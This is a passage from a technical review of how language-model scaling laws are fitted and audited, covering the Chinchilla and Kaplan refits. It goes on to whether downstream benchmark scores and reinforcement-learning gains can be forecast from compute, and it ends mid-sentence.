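The fit uses a Huber loss with δ set to 0.001, so errors above about 0.1% count in proportion to their size rather than its square. A 2% error counts 39 times as much as a 0.1% error under this loss, compared with 400 times under squared error.

Fitting the logarithm of the loss also gives more weight to the larger runs, which have lower losses and are closer in scale to the forecast. An error of 0.01 nats is 0.25% of a loss of 4 but 0.5% of a loss of 2, so with squared errors it counts four times as much at the lower loss. The effect is stronger in fields where models' errors span a wider range. *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* (2026), which studies models of atoms, fits logarithms partly so that the poor results from its smallest datasets don't dominate the curve.

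Researchers haven't settled which version extrapolates better. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined six real sets of runs and found no strong evidence that noise varies with the compute budget, which supports plain squared error. Mlodozeniec and Frei report, but only anecdotally, that using errors on the logarithm of the loss gave better extrapolations.

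Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of loss and compute is a common shortcut, but it works only if loss follows a power law with no floor, or if the analyst already knows the floor very accurately and subtracts it first.

### A published fit that stopped too early

No formula gives the best constants directly, so analysts use an optimiser, a program that starts from a guess and adjusts the constants until the misfit stops falling. The optimiser can get stuck in a poor solution, so Hoffmann and colleagues ran theirs from a grid of 4,500 starting combinations and kept the best result, but their fit went wrong for a different reason.

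In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI checked the fit. The losses were not public, so they recovered data for 245 runs from a chart in the original paper. They read model size and compute from each point's position, and loss from its colour to within about 0.01. They then refitted the same formula with the same error function, leaving out five runs with fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, which had unusually high losses.

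Their fit gave a loss floor of 1.82 and a data exponent β of 0.366, compared with 1.69 and 0.285 in the original fit by Hoffmann and colleagues. Including the five outliers raised the floor to 1.89 and β to 0.452. The table gives the loss that each set of constants predicts for the best split between parameters and tokens.

| Fit | Floor | 10^20 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
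| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.69 | 2.55 | 1.90 | 1.79 |
| Refit without the five outliers | 1.82 | 2.55 | 1.96 | 1.88 |
| Refit with the five outliers | 1.89 | 2.55 | 2.00 | 1.93 |

At 10^20 FLOP, well inside the range of the runs, the three curves are too close to choose between. At 10^26 FLOP, they differ by up to 0.14 nats. The invented example showed the same pattern, but these curves use constants that people have actually used.

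The original team confirmed that the cause was averaging the error over the runs instead of summing it. This made each improvement look so small that the optimiser stopped before it reached the best constants. Rounding added a further error. The paper printed β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which overstates the penalty for limited text by about 13% for a run on 100 billion tokens. The correction also lowers the recommended ratio from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20, the usual rule of thumb.

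The early stop also made the confidence intervals far too narrow. Analysts often estimate uncertainty with the bootstrap, in which they repeatedly draw a random sample of runs from the original set, with repeats allowed, refit the curve, and see how much the constants vary. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that governs the best model size. Their results hardly varied because the optimiser had barely moved from its starting point on each sample. The Epoch team drew 4,000 samples and got an 80% interval about 50 times wider. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would require some 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data again and also found an interval more than 40 times wider than the published one, centred on about 0.50.

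That uncertainty matters for frontier training runs, because at 10^26 FLOP or more the refit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

The bootstrap doesn't work with only a few runs. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) calls a bootstrap from only three points "essentially degenerate", because the fitted line can hardly vary with so few points.

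### A good fit to biased runs

The second audit concerns the runs themselves. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, set out to explain why Kaplan and colleagues had recommended growing models so much faster than Hoffmann and colleagues did. They trained 16 model sizes, from 5 to 901 million parameters, on two datasets, for over 900 runs in total. Starting from Kaplan's setup, they corrected one thing at a time and re-estimated the exponent for the best model size. These are the results on RefinedWeb, the larger dataset:

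| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup, reproduced | 0.835 |
| Also counting the last layer | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.602 |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.571 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.497 |

Kaplan and colleagues did not count the compute used by a language model's last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for every possible token. Leaving it out barely affected the accuracy of the count for large models but missed about 90% of the compute per token for the smallest. They gave every model the same long warmup, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate rises from near zero, so small models needed extra text to get through it. Their batch size, the amount of text processed before each update, was also too large for small models, which received only a few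 hundred updates before their compute ran out.

Each of these problems is worst at small scale. Together they made the estimated optimal model size too low there, which made the fitted line too steep. The resulting error grows with extrapolation. For 10,000 times the compute, the optimal model is about 2,200 times larger with an exponent of 0.835, but about 97 times larger with 0.497.

Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the disagreement mainly to the learning-rate schedule. But matching the decay to each run only moved the exponent from 0.602 to 0.571, and the final setup reached 0.497 with no decay. Decay lowers the loss but has little effect on the best split between parameters and tokens. Pearce and Song also traced much of the disagreement to how parameters were counted in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024). When they simulated the Chinchilla study at small scale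 and left out the parameters of the vocabulary table, they got exponents close to Kaplan's.

The straight line through the reproduced Kaplan results had an R² of 0.999 (1 would be a perfect fit), and the 95% bootstrap interval for its exponent ran from 0.82 to 0.85. The corrected line had an R² of 0.997. R² and the bootstrap interval could not reveal the problem, because neither tests whether the runs themselves were sound.

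Weighting has the same limitation. Porian and colleagues gave less weight to compute budgets whose best model size was more uncertain, so a sweep with a clear minimum counted for more than a flat one. This reduces the influence of noise, but it doesn't correct errors that recur in every run, which the wrong warmup can cause in small models.

### How much freedom analysts have

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Of these, 45 gave a fitted law, but only 28 described how they had fitted it, 19 shared analysis code and 17 provided scores or model checkpoints. Papers that stated how many data points they used for each law usually had fewer than 50, and sometimes as few as four. Most papers did not report any meaningful check of the law.

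The team then refitted three datasets: the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, Porian's runs, and their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. They varied one choice at a time and looked at how this changed the recommended model size and amount of text.

- **Formula.** Forcing the two exponents to be equal brought all three datasets close to Hoffmann's published law. With free exponents, only Porian's data came close. Kaplan's formula kept recommending a single token of training data, which is absurd.
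- **Runs kept.** When the team kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the law recommended fewer than 18 for budgets above 10^22 FLOP. When they kept only runs with at least 22, it recommended more than 22. Dropping the largest models also shifted the recommendation considerably.
- **Training settings.** Using one learning rate for all sizes, without tuning it for each, changed the results dramatically.
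- **Starting points.** On the Chinchilla data, starting from Hoffmann's published constants returned nearly the same constants, although the full grid of starting points found a better fit.
- **Error function and optimiser.** Changing the error function mattered less than most other choices, but still left a wide range of recommendations. Many optimisers agreed with each other, and the exceptions followed no obvious pattern.

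The result on starting points is a problem for replications, because an analyst who starts the fit from a well-known published estimate may get that estimate back. Li and colleagues offer a checklist for reporting but say that no known procedure guarantees a good fit.

### Better estimators

Some of this dependence on the fitting method is avoidable. At each compute budget, many developers train models of several sizes and fit a parabola to their losses to find the best size, as Hoffmann and colleagues did in their second method. Czech and colleagues showed that this gives slightly wrong answers even on data with no noise. If the exponents for parameters and tokens differ, the true curve is asymmetric, so the parabola's lowest point misses the true minimum. With Chinchilla's constants, the error is 0.3% if the models range from half to twice the best size, and 4.1% if they range from a sixteenth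 to sixteen times the best size.

Errors can be larger with real sweeps. When the published Llama 3 data were extrapolated to the 3.8×10^25 FLOP used to train the largest model, the parabola method recommended about 60% more tokens than a direct fit of the loss formula. The team estimates that this would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million. Most of the disagreement between the two methods disappeared after the team removed sweeps that were off-centre or too flat to show a clear minimum.

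Their alternative makes the direct fit easier. Once the two exponents are fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so least squares finds the best values of all three at once. The optimiser then searches over only the two exponents, which is few enough to try a dense grid of values, so starting points are no longer a concern. But the method relies on squared error and doesn't carry over directly to the Huber loss on logarithms.

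Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a search that handles the Huber loss and can prove how close a fit is to the best one. They rewrite the formula so that raising any constant raises every predicted loss in the fitted range. The search starts with a box, which is a range of possible values for each constant. Setting every constant to its lowest value in the box gives the lowest predictions, and setting every constant to its highest value gives the highest. If no prediction between those limits could match the runs as well as a fit already found, the algorithm discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box in two and repeats. A similar search finds the highest and lowest forecasts among all nearly optimal fits. This took under a minute per forecast for a formula with three constants, but required too much computation for five constants at the precision they needed.

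Choosing better pilot runs may improve a forecast as much as fitting the curve better. In *Spend Less, Fit Better*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) choose each pilot run by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the large run, relative to the training budget it uses. Their method often came close to the accuracy of a forecast fitted to the full set of runs, while using about 10% of the training budget.

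### What a trustworthy forecast should pass

A developer should record the forecast before the large run starts, as Marin did for its runs of 10^23 FLOP. There are so many defensible ways to fit the curve that an analyst who already knows the result can nearly always find one that matches it. The record should include the formula, the runs used, the error function and the training recipe.

The forecast should also come from a method that has predicted larger runs left out of the fit. Zhao adds that those runs should be at the scale where decisions will be made. Many tests stop far short of that. Porian and colleagues checked their loss curve on one model with about three times the compute of the fitted runs, and *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* tested its laws at five times. Both checks are sensible, but they are weak evidence for a forecast at 300 times. In the invented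 example, the predictions of curves A and B for a test run would differ by only 0.019 nats at ten times the largest measured compute, and by 0.042 at a hundred times.

A third requirement is a stated interval, with a list of the uncertainties it includes. Repeating runs with different random seeds shows how much of the scatter is noise. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* also recommends checking whether the remaining errors drift with scale, which would suggest that the slope or floor is changing. Bootstrap intervals cover noise in the runs but not a bias that all the small runs share, as the tight interval around Kaplan's exponent showed.

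Finally, the developer should fit a rival formula and compare the forecasts. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) does this by fitting several formulas to runs below a compute threshold and scoring them on the runs above it. A formula that fits the known runs more closely may not forecast much better. On the Farseer collection of runs, the *Skaling* formula had about half the error of Hoffmann's within the fitted range (0.41 against 0.77), but almost the same error on the runs furthest from that range (2.32 against 2.46).

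An artificial test in *Ambiguous Fits* shows why even a rigorous interval needs this comparison. The researchers generated data from a power law that changes slope partway and has no floor, then fitted the usual formula, which includes a floor. At 300 times the largest run, every fit within 1% of the best predicted a loss between 0.12 and 0.24. The true value was about 0.045, far below that interval, because the change of slope had been fitted as the approach to a floor.

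## Can pretraining compute predict scores on real tasks?

A developer can forecast pretraining loss accurately and still not know what share of programming problems the finished model will solve. Researchers have several methods for predicting task scores from compute. These methods work fairly well when the small models can already do some of the task, the training recipe stays fixed and the large run isn't too much larger than the small ones. When every small model scores at chance, none of the methods has a good record.

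### How steady progress can look like a jump

Many tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used a simple model to show what this does to a scaling curve. Let ℓ be a language model's average loss on each token of the correct answer. It then gives each of those tokens a probability of about e^−ℓ. If the tokens are independent, it gets all n of them right with probability

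accuracy = (e^−ℓ)^n = e^−nℓ.

The invented numbers below assume that each tenfold increase in compute halves the loss per token.

| Compute, relative to the first run | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per answer token | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Probability of getting one token right | 20% | 45% | 67% | 82% | 90% | 95% |
| Average wrong tokens in a five-token answer | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
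| Whole five-token answers right | 0.03% | 1.8% | 14% | 37% | 61% | 78% |
| Whole 20-token answers right | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.03% | 1.8% | 14% | 37% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the start, but the share of five-token answers that are entirely correct stays near zero for the first two models and then climbs rapidly. With 20-token answers, the climb starts two columns later. On a test of 200 of these longer problems, the first three models would probably all score zero, because even the third gets only about one in 3,000 right.

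Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in OpenAI's GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size, while the number of tokens that would need correcting fell steadily. When they generated more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula implies. They acknowledge that tokens aren't independent, since a carrying mistake in an addition problem, for example, can make two digits wrong at once.

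The same formula suggests a way to forecast such scores. Taking logarithms gives −log(accuracy) = nℓ, so if the loss per token follows a power law in compute, −log(accuracy) does too. The method needs small models that sometimes succeed. OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4 had the same requirement and also used the logarithm of the pass rate.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper collects dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of compute, then rose well above chance. On one set of arithmetic problems, the rise came at about 2×10^22 FLOP for GPT-3 but at 10^23 FLOP for LaMDA, a family of Google models. The threshold therefore depends on the model family as well as the task.

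One of their examples shows that a flat curve can mislead even experts. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 2.5×10^24 FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute, without the architectural change that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

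Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such jumps come from the choice of metric. They found that over 92% of the claimed cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, were scored either by exact matching of the answer text or by all-or-nothing marking of multiple-choice questions. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, the jumps disappeared. They also produced apparent emergence in image models, where nobody had reported it before, by choosing a strict enough metric.

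Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation a year earlier and thought it incomplete. They agreed that exact matching could hide gradual progress, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even among models whose scores were still near chance. But they also saw jumps on classification tasks, and they pointed out that strict marking of final answers doesn't explain why the quality of intermediate steps rises above chance. Most importantly for forecasting, they couldn't use the improving loss to predict the scale at which the score would start to rise.

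Later work accepts part of each position. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear only once pretraining loss falls below a threshold, even when measured with continuous metrics. They propose defining emergence by loss instead of model size. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. For some of the jumps that remain, repeating training with different random seeds produces two separate clusters of results.

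The dispute confuses how sharp a jump is with how predictable it is. A bank needs every digit of a sum to be correct, so exact matching is the right metric for it, even if the curve is abrupt. If the per-token formula holds, a developer can still forecast that curve from small models. But multiple-choice tests show that a smooth metric doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

### Why the wrong options matter

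On a multiple-choice test, the score also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) follows the calculation from loss to score step by step. The testing software takes the probability the model gives each option, divides the correct option's probability by the total for all the options, and marks the question right if the correct option has the largest share.

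Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.010 and the three wrong ones 0.008, 0.005 and 0.002, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct option 0.020 and the wrong ones 0.025, 0.010 and 0.005. Its loss on the correct answer is 0.69 nats lower, but it gets the question wrong because it gives one of the wrong options a higher probability.

The team tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks and measured how closely the result on each question correlated with compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When the correct answer's probability was divided by the total for the available options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Marking the answers right or wrong reduced the correlations further, and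 using the Brier score didn't restore them. So the Brier score, which made LaMDA's jumps disappear in the earlier study, doesn't necessarily make scores predictable.

These fluctuations don't average out over a large test. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score changes only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer, so the gains and losses need not balance. A full forecast would need to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question. The team found that these probabilities tend to rise with that of the correct answer, which might make such a forecast possible. But for a given probability of the correct answer, they varied by several orders of magnitude.

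Guessing also makes low scores hard to interpret. On a four-option test with 200 questions, random guessing scores 25% on average, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a model whose true accuracy is 27% is hard to distinguish from one that guesses at random. The test would need about 1,900 questions for that two-point difference to equal two standard errors.

### Two-stage forecasts

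One way around these problems is to forecast the loss on the correct answers and then convert it into a score. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta did this for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and used 3.8×10^25 FLOP of training compute. Meta trained small models with compute budgets from 6×10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and took the best model size at each budget. It used these models to fit a straight line relating compute to the normalized loss on the correct answers to ARC Challenge. It then fitted a sigmoid relating that loss to accuracy.

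The forecast extrapolated by an impressive factor of 3,800 and only slightly underestimated the final score, and Meta called it quite accurate. But Meta showed the forecast for a single benchmark and gave no numerical error. It also fitted the sigmoid partly to its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than any of the new small models. Only the first step therefore extrapolated the full distance. The second depended on loss and accuracy being related in the same way in the Llama 2 models, which had a different data mixture and tokenizer. A developer without a previous generation of large models couldn't have made the forecast this way.

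Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, developed a similar two-step procedure that needs only a ladder of small models, which takes little compute to train. It applies to tests where the model ranks a fixed set of answers. For programming problems or open-ended questions, it isn't obvious which loss to use as the intermediate step. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that each fit of this type is specific to one benchmark and one kind of model, so its constants don't carry over to others.

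The second step can also magnify errors from the first, which makes forecasts least reliable while a model is improving fastest. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test rises from 25% to 100% as the loss on the correct answer, L, falls, following the curve 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^(8(L − 1))). At the curve's midpoint, where L is 1.0, an error of 0.03 nats shifts the predicted score by 4.5 percentage points. At a loss of 0.5, the same error shifts it by about a third of a point.

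### Fitting scores directly to compute

A team at Apple skipped the intermediate step. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy Q to training compute C with

−log(Q) = A/C^α,

where A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. This is the relation that the per-token formula implies if loss follows a power law with no floor, although the team presents it as a purely empirical finding. For multiple-choice tests, they first correct for guessing. A score of 55% with four options, for example, becomes (55 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 40%.

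If α is 0.2, a model with a corrected score of 40% has −log(Q) = 0.92. Ten times the compute multiplies this by 0.63, which gives 0.58 and a score of 56%. Another factor of ten gives 69%. Cutting the original model's compute by successive factors of ten gives 23%, 10% and 3%. The formula produces an S-shaped curve with only two constants to fit, which leaves less room for the ambiguity common in loss forecasts. It also assumes that enough compute would bring every score to 100%, which can't be quite right for benchmarks with mislabelled questions. For these, the team offers a version with a lower maximum score.

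They trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters, and tested the formula on twelve benchmarks. They fitted it to runs of up to 6×10^21 FLOP and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute, all with 20 training tokens per parameter. The average error was 2.0 percentage points. The largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Scores on LBPP, a programming test, were low, so an error of 1.5 points was 13% of the score.

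In a separate comparison with two-stage forecasts, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for the two-stage versions. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to errors that compound from one step to the next. But the two-stage curves also fitted the known runs less closely on average, so their shape may have been part of the problem. These two-stage forecasts also didn't use larger, older models, as Meta's had.

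Two extensions make the direct method more useful for planning. One replaces compute with separate terms for parameters and training tokens, as in Hoffmann's loss formula but without the floor:

−log(Q) = A/N^α + B/D^β.

This lets a developer forecast the score of a small model trained for much longer than usual. Its average error was 1.8 points on the held-out runs, which included every run at the highest ratio of tokens to parameters. The other extension predicts pass@k on programming problems from compute and the number of attempts. Its average error on HumanEval was 2.8 points.

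All these forecasts depend on the training text. The main mixture was 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematical reasoning. When the team trained only on C4, a collection of web text, scores on general questions still followed the formula, but mathematics and coding scores stayed at chance. The team would have learned little about how a model with a better mixture would score by training on C4 with more compute.

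### Learning from models that already exist

Researchers can also use the published scores of other people's models instead of training a ladder. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) relates compute to a few underlying capability measures derived from public models' benchmark scores. The scores can be reduced to a few measures because they tend to rise and fall together. This takes little compute, but the models differ in data, architecture and later training as well as compute, so it is hard to tell which of these caused an improvement.

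*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* tries to reduce this problem by estimating the best score a developer can realistically reach. Zhang, Jin and colleagues collected scores for about 7,000 models, measured after any instruction tuning or RL. They fitted a sigmoid in the logarithm of pretraining compute so that about 98% of models fall below it. At 10^24 FLOP, the curve is at 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

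The team fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it against models released in the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Across all six, the error in that share averaged 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute, which is a smaller improvement than one might expect. The team checked only the range of compute that both periods shared, so the result tests forecasts for newer models but not for larger ones.

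Mathematics was the clearest exception. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the estimated boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% for the earliest models in the data to 94% for the latest. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. A curve fitted to the earlier models would have underestimated newer models' mathematics scores, because developers had found better ways to use the same pretraining compute. Base models scored far below the boundary in mathematics but close to it on knowledge tests, which suggests that training after pretraining accounts for much of the gap in mathematics. Where training practice is changing quickly, the boundary is more useful for describing current models than for forecasting the scores of future ones.

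### Following an expert's solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still predict many of the right steps. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) use this to get information about models whose scores are at chance. They take a solution written by a human expert or a stronger model and measure how well the model they are testing predicts each token. The test takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate any text.

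At each token t, they calculate a measure m_t, such as whether the expert's token is among the model's five most likely choices. They then take a weighted average over the solution,

proxy = Σ(w_t · m_t) / Σ(w_t),

where the weights w_t can give more importance to rare tokens, for example, or to places where the model is uncertain. Ten measures and eight weightings give 80 proxies. Ordinary loss on the expert's solution is one of them, with equal weights on every token.

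The team tested the proxies for choosing training data, using an existing set of models trained on 25 different bodies of text. The goal was to predict which of any two would produce the better billion-parameter model. The best proxy ranked more than 85% of pairs correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. Predicting as accurately from small models' benchmark scores took about 10,000 times as much compute as using the proxy. However, the team picked this proxy from the 80 after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose one in advance might do worse.

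Proxies also helped to rank finished models. Across 18 models and six difficult reasoning benchmarks, a combination of proxies had an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would be a perfect ranking) with the true scores on benchmarks left out of the fit. The correlation was only 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. But a developer can't predict a model's score from a correct ranking alone.

The closest thing to a capability forecast was a test on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Patel and colleagues fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps and predicted scores on ten benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The average error was 2.4 points with the proxies, 5.9 with pretraining loss and 5.5 with compute, but the proxies gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, the proxy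 forecast was off by 6.9 points, while the compute forecast was almost exactly right.

This forecast was made within a single training run, so it doesn't show that proxies measured on small models can predict the score of a much larger one. The ten benchmarks were also fairly easy multiple-choice tests. The team had no comparable forecast for hard reasoning benchmarks, where small models are most likely to score no better than chance and a good proxy would be most useful.

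### How often scores improve smoothly

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) present the best-known challenge to this work in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, which related task performance to loss on held-out text with a simple exponential formula. They found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of the 46 (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, were too noisy to interpret, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden climb.

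Lourie and colleagues sorted the curves by shape and didn't test whether fits to small runs predicted larger ones, so their result doesn't mean that forecasts fail 61% of the time. The 39% is a better guide to how often a developer will find a simple trend to extrapolate. Patel and colleagues cite the study as showing that most such fits fail to extrapolate, which goes further than the evidence.

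Gadre and colleagues had themselves said that single tasks can be hard to predict, and that averages over many tasks show clearer trends. Those averages may be enough for comparing training recipes, but they don't help a team that needs to predict one particular ability.

Lourie and colleagues' examples of reversals are more worrying, because they arise from choices that seem harmless. The examples use models that Gadre and colleagues had trained on different bodies of web text, including C4 and RedPajama. The models and their scores stayed the same, and only the held-out text used to measure loss changed. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models when loss was measured on C4, but at a lower loss when it was measured on computer code. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending to a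 passage, the two groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models looked much better when it was measured on code.

Trends can also depend on how a team sets up the test. On CommonsenseQA, scores in Gadre's experiments rose and fell as models scaled up, while models from another project followed a clean trend. The two projects differed in model design and in how they presented the questions, and Gadre's version offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the other project's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range to reveal one.

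### How far pass rates extrapolate

None of Gadre's 46 tasks required a model to write out its own solution, as coding and mathematics usually do. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied such tasks with the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They gave each model many attempts at 128 problems from GSM8K and fitted

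−log(pass@k) = E + A/C^α,

with a separate fit for each number of attempts k. They then repeatedly left out the most expensive models and tried to forecast the largest one, which had used about 2.2×10^22 FLOP.

For one or 100 attempts, the forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models with at least about 1/100 of the target model's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the fit needed models with at least about 1/30 of the target's compute. When the fit used only smaller models, the fitted constants were unstable and the errors grew.

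Within that range, the forecast error for up to a hundred attempts settled at about 10% of −log(pass@k). The forecast would therefore fall between 3.7% and 6.7% if the true pass rate were 5%, and between 47% and 54% if it were 50%. This is accurate enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but not to predict which of two similar recipes will score higher.

Allowing more attempts lowered the fitted floor E from about 2 for a single attempt to nearly zero by a hundred. Because e^−2 is 0.14, a floor of 2 implies that pass@1 could never exceed about 14% with this recipe, however much compute was used. A second formula, with separate terms for parameters and tokens, put the single-attempt floor at 3.87, which implies a limit of only 2%. This formula fitted the models more closely overall but didn't predict the largest one much better, so neither limit is very reliable. For some purposes,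 a developer may do better to forecast pass@100, where the floor is close to zero, and treat pass@1 as a separate problem.

The team also tried predicting pass rates from the probability that each model gave to a reference solution. The constants in this formula barely changed even when the fit used only models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. This stability is encouraging and fits Patel's later results. But the formula's forecasts were only about as accurate as those from the other formulas. To use it for a model that doesn't exist yet, a developer would also have to forecast that probability first.

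These limits come from one old family of models, and the team used checkpoints saved partway through training rather than finished runs. Forecasts for models trained with a modern recipe might extrapolate further. Meta's Llama 3 forecast extrapolated much further, but it was for multiple-choice questions and used larger models to help fit its second step. Apple extrapolated by a factor of at most 6.7, which is well inside the limit, so we can't tell from its small errors whether the direct formula would hold at a factor of 1,000.

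### Does the direct method answer its critics?

Krajewski and colleagues cite Lourie's paper as an example of the view that task scores can't be forecast reliably, and they present their own results as a challenge to that view. The two studies differ in almost every important way.

| | Krajewski and colleagues | Lourie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 12 popular benchmarks, including mathematics and coding | 46 tasks, none with written solutions |
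| Predictor | Training compute | Loss on a chosen held-out text |
| Training data | One mixture at a time | Several bodies of text compared |
| Evidence | Error on runs up to 6.7 times larger | Shape of the curve across existing models |

Predicting from compute avoids one of the problems Lourie identified, because it doesn't require choosing a held-out text. Using a single training recipe and data mixture removes another source of reversals. A developer planning its next model can usually do both.

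The choice of tasks and runs also made scores easier for Krajewski and colleagues to predict. Their twelve tasks include only one, HellaSwag, of those Lourie and colleagues use to illustrate changed or reversed trends. Krajewski and colleagues also left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, because noise in those runs disturbed the fit. That is reasonable for estimating a curve, but it removes the flat early stretch that makes sudden improvements hard to foresee. The formula can predict how quickly a score will rise once it has started rising, but it is much less useful for predicting when the rise will start.

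Krajewski and colleagues largely accept these limits, writing that reliable extrapolation begins only above a compute threshold that differs by task, and that a forecast holds for a particular data mixture. Lourie and colleagues accept that predictable trends often exist and ask developers to verify them in their own setting. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how many tasks scale predictably. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which cites both studies, still describes reliable prediction of task scores as a challenge. A fairer test of the direct formula would apply it to all 46 of Lourie's tasks, include the runs that score near chance, and measure its error on models at least a hundred times larger than those used to fit it.

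## Does performance improve predictably with more reinforcement learning?

Pretraining raises task scores only as a side effect of learning to predict text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer rewards correct answers directly and can plot the share of correct answers against compute during the run. These curves are often smooth enough to extrapolate. But most published forecasts only extend the curve of a run already under way, to two or three times the compute used so far, and they work only if training stays stable.

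### One step of training

Most RL studies of language models use problems that a program can check, such as mathematics with a known answer or code with tests. In one training step, the model writes several answers to each problem in a batch, and the checker gives each answer a reward. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer's reward r with the average for the same problem:

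advantage of answer i = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G),

where G is the number of answers. Suppose the model writes 16 answers and gets four right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The update makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Many versions also divide the advantages by their standard deviation.

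If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The set of useful problems therefore changes as the model improves. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) gives a related reason to doubt that pretraining's regularities carry over to RL. In RL the model generates its own training data, which changes with every update, whereas the text in a pretraining run is fixed.

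### The sigmoid law

The most thorough study of these curves is by a team working at Meta. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing RL recipes, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They held out 1,000 problems from a set of 53,000 mathematics problems and trained on the rest. Every 100 steps, the model answered each held-out problem 16 times. They then fitted the average pass rate R to compute C, measured in GPU-hours:

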